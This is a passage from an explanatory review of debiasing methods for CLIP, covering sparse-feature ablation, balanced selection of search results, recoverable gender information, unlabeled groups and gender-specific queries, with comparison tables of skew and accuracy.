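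An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, debias CLIP with a sparse autoencoder, which they train on face pictures or captions without labels. They then use labels to find features active in at least 90% of the examples of one group, such as women, but below that threshold in every other group. For each group, they take the one of these features with the highest average activation, set it to zero, and rebuild the embedding. Rebuilding loses detail, so they mix 60% of the rebuilt embedding with 40% of the original.

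They tested the method and several earlier ones on FairFace, using queries about adjectives, occupations and activities. Bend-VLM computes a separate correction for each query, and SANER trains an extra layer to remove gender from neutral phrases. The table shows the MaxSkew for gender with ViT-B/16.

| Correction | Adjectives | Occupations | Activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.219 | 0.335 | 0.198 |
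| Berg and colleagues' learned prompts | 0.119 | 0.298 | 0.193 |
| Chuang and colleagues' projection | 0.154 | 0.374 | 0.150 |
| Bend-VLM | 0.108 | 0.102 | 0.098 |
| SANER | 0.089 | 0.145 | 0.077 |
| Sparse features, pictures | 0.142 | 0.215 | 0.200 |
| Sparse features, text | 0.071 | 0.162 | 0.142 |

The learned prompts nearly halved the skew for adjectives, the kind of query they were trained on, but barely changed it for occupations and activities. Projection increased the skew for occupations. Switching off features on the text side gave the best result for adjectives, but Bend-VLM and SANER did better on occupations and activities. On a larger CLIP model, unlike on the smaller one, correcting the images worked better than correcting the text.

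An and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, fell from 99.5% to 97.5% when they corrected the pictures and from 99.1% to 98.5% when they corrected the text. A harder test would probably show a larger loss. With fully rebuilt image embeddings, accuracy was only 59.1% even on these ten classes.

A control experiment in the same study raises doubts about how the method works for gender. Switching off randomly chosen features of the image encoder gave a gender skew of 0.141, against 0.139 for switching off the gender features. Most of the improvement on the image side therefore seems to come from rebuilding the embedding, which blurs everything, including gender. This differs from the ablation of attention heads, where removing random heads had almost no effect. For age and race, the choice of features did matter. Switching off age features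 gave an age skew of 0.832, against 0.958 for random ones, and for race the figures were 0.558 and 0.610.

### Changing only the results

Even if a correction removed all gender information from the embeddings, the first page of results would still have about the same gender mix as the archive. Kong and colleagues therefore correct the page of results directly.

Their method first sorts the archive into pictures of men, pictures of women, and pictures where gender is absent or unclear. It then fills the results page step by step. Suppose the best remaining picture of a male doctor has a similarity of 0.29 to the query, the best of a female doctor 0.27, and the best unclear picture, an empty consulting room, 0.275. The pair's average of 0.28 is higher than 0.275, so the method adds both doctors to the page. If the next pair averages 0.27, it adds the consulting room before that pair.

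The labels can come from people, from a trained classifier, or from CLIP itself, which compares each picture with phrases such as "male doctor" and "female doctor". The table shows results for the Google pictures of 45 occupations. Bias is the average imbalance among the first 100 pictures retrieved, regardless of direction.

| Correction | Bias | Relevant pictures found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 58.3% |
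| CLIP-clip | 0.377 | 47.0% |
| Learned prompts | 0.637 | 59.3% |
| Balanced selection, labels from CLIP | 0.056 | 46.1% |
| Balanced selection, labels from people | 0.000 | 49.1% |

Balanced selection nearly eliminated the imbalance and found about as many relevant pictures as CLIP-clip. Some relevant pictures had to be left out to balance the results. If an occupation's 100 pictures show 82 men and 18 women, a balanced page of 100 can include at most 50 of the men and all 18 women, and the other 32 places have to go to women from other occupations. For a set with an average imbalance of about 0.64, even a perfect search engine with balanced results could find only about 68% of the relevant pictures.

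Balanced selection reduces accuracy more when a user wants one particular picture. On Flickr30K, the right picture came first in 67.2% of searches with CLIP and in 41.2% with balanced selection, probably because the method adds pictures of people to the results in pairs and the better match may come second. The right picture was in the top ten almost as often with balanced selection (92.6%) as with CLIP (93.6%). The method therefore suits browsing a page of results better than looking for a known photograph.

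How much the method reduces bias depends on the labels. For skin tone, the bias fell from 0.500 to 0.096 when a trained classifier supplied the labels, but only to 0.257 or 0.313, depending on the wording, when CLIP supplied them. Kong and colleagues add that it may be impossible to get reliable labels for an attribute such as religion. To use the method, a search service also has to sort everyone in its archive by appearance.

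### Can gender be recovered from what remains?

In a 2019 study of word embeddings, Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg argued that such corrections hide bias without removing it. After a projection had made words gender-neutral, the words that stereotypes link to women still remained close to one another. Berg and colleagues cite this work as their reason for not trying to remove bias from the embeddings themselves.

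The same could easily happen in CLIP. Even without a gender direction, an image embedding must still represent long hair, neckties and handbags, or CLIP could not find pictures of them. A new classifier could combine these clues to infer gender. DeAR's training shows only that one classifier fails, and a different one might succeed. Chuang and colleagues' calibration also leaves some gender difference in the text embeddings. For 20 jobs that they had not used to compute the calibration, the average distance between the "male" and "female" versions of the phrase fell from 0.54 to 0.16.

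One reply is that recoverable information does no harm unless something uses it. A search for "doctor" depends only on each image's similarity to "doctor". If these similarities are the same for women and men, it doesn't matter that another program could tell which images show women and which show men. Berg and colleagues built this idea into their method by giving their adversary only the similarity scores, not the embeddings.

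The reply is sound for a search engine with a known set of queries. It is less convincing for CLIP as a general tool, because users can type anything and developers train new classifiers on its embeddings. Such protection can be narrow, as Berg and colleagues' own prompts worked for adjectives but hardly at all for occupations.

### Groups without labels

Most of these methods learn from face datasets labeled for gender, age and race. It is still unclear whether they also help groups defined by other traits, and the evidence so far is discouraging.

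Berg and colleagues reported that extra vectors trained only to hide gender also reduced the racial MaxSkew on FairFace by 40%, from 0.549 to about 0.33. However, these vectors were trained without the caption goal and had cut search accuracy on Flickr30K from 85.9% to 64.2%. FairFace contains similar numbers of people from each race, so a less accurate search will return a more even mix. Part of the 40% reduction may therefore reflect worse searching. An and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Switching off the gender features in the image encoder gave a racial skew of 0.609, almost the same as the 0.610 from switching off random features.

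A method that reduces bias for one attribute on one dataset can also barely reduce it on another. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026) adapts CLIP while it is in use. For age, it reduced the MaxSkew on one face dataset from 0.421 to 0.151, far more than any earlier method in the comparison. On a second face dataset, the skew fell only from 0.657 to 0.641, and on FACET from 0.744 to 0.742. Its figures for the earlier methods are identical to those of Zhang and colleagues, so they aren't a new test of those methods. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, CLIP-clip with ViT-B/32 and dimensions chosen on UTKFace even raised the gender skew on FairFace, from 0.138 to 0.253.

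Another gap is that balancing each attribute separately can miss combinations of them. A page of 100 results with 50 women with lighter skin and 50 men with darker skin is balanced by gender and by skin tone but contains no women with darker skin. Lian and colleagues, who compared recent methods in 2026, found that earlier work had mostly treated one attribute at a time. Covering several at once can also weaken the correction. When Zhang and colleagues trained one module for gender, age and race together, the age skew on FairFace fell only from 0.657 to 0.649, while a module trained on age alone reduced it to 0.608.

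Methods that define groups in words can be used when images have no group labels. For example, a projection can be computed from the difference between CLIP's embeddings of "a photo of a Muslim person" and "a photo of a Christian person". But this works only as well as CLIP's text encoder represents the group. The word "White" is a poor match even for White faces, so a direction based on it may miss much of what distinguishes pictures of White people.

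### Queries that ask for a gender

Projecting out gender also removes it from queries where the user wants it, such as "male nurse". In the two-dimensional example, this query might lie at (0.8, −0.6), with a similarity of 1.0 to the picture of the male nurse and 0.28 to that of the female nurse. The projection turns it into (1, 0), which is also the corrected embedding of "nurse". Both pictures then have a similarity of 0.8 to the query, and the word "male" no longer has any effect.

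The usual tests can miss this problem. Wang and colleagues tested CLIP-clip only with gender-neutral captions, so the loss of two to three points does not measure how well it handles a search for "a female surfboarder". ImageNet accuracy is also a poor check, because few of ImageNet's classes concern people.

One solution is to correct only neutral queries, as SANER does. A search service can do the same with balanced selection by turning it off when a query names a gender. Lian and colleagues instead weaken the gender component without deleting it. They choose the point where what remains of the component (L) equals the distance the embedding has moved from the original (V). Since V grows as L shrinks, this point keeps the larger of the two as small as possible.

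For "nurse" at (0.96, 0.28), the gender component drops from 0.28 to about 0.03. For "male nurse" at (0.8, −0.6), the same calculation changes it from −0.6 to about −0.13, and the similarities become 0.87 for the man's picture and 0.72 for the woman's. The man's picture still ranks first, but by a much smaller margin. In a large archive, a margin that small would result in more pictures of women among the search results.

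Skipping the correction is harder with methods that alter the image embeddings. A search service that has stored only corrected embeddings can't recover the gender information for the occasional query that needs it. It would have to store the original embeddings as well, and use the corrected ones for "nurse" and the originals for "male nurse".
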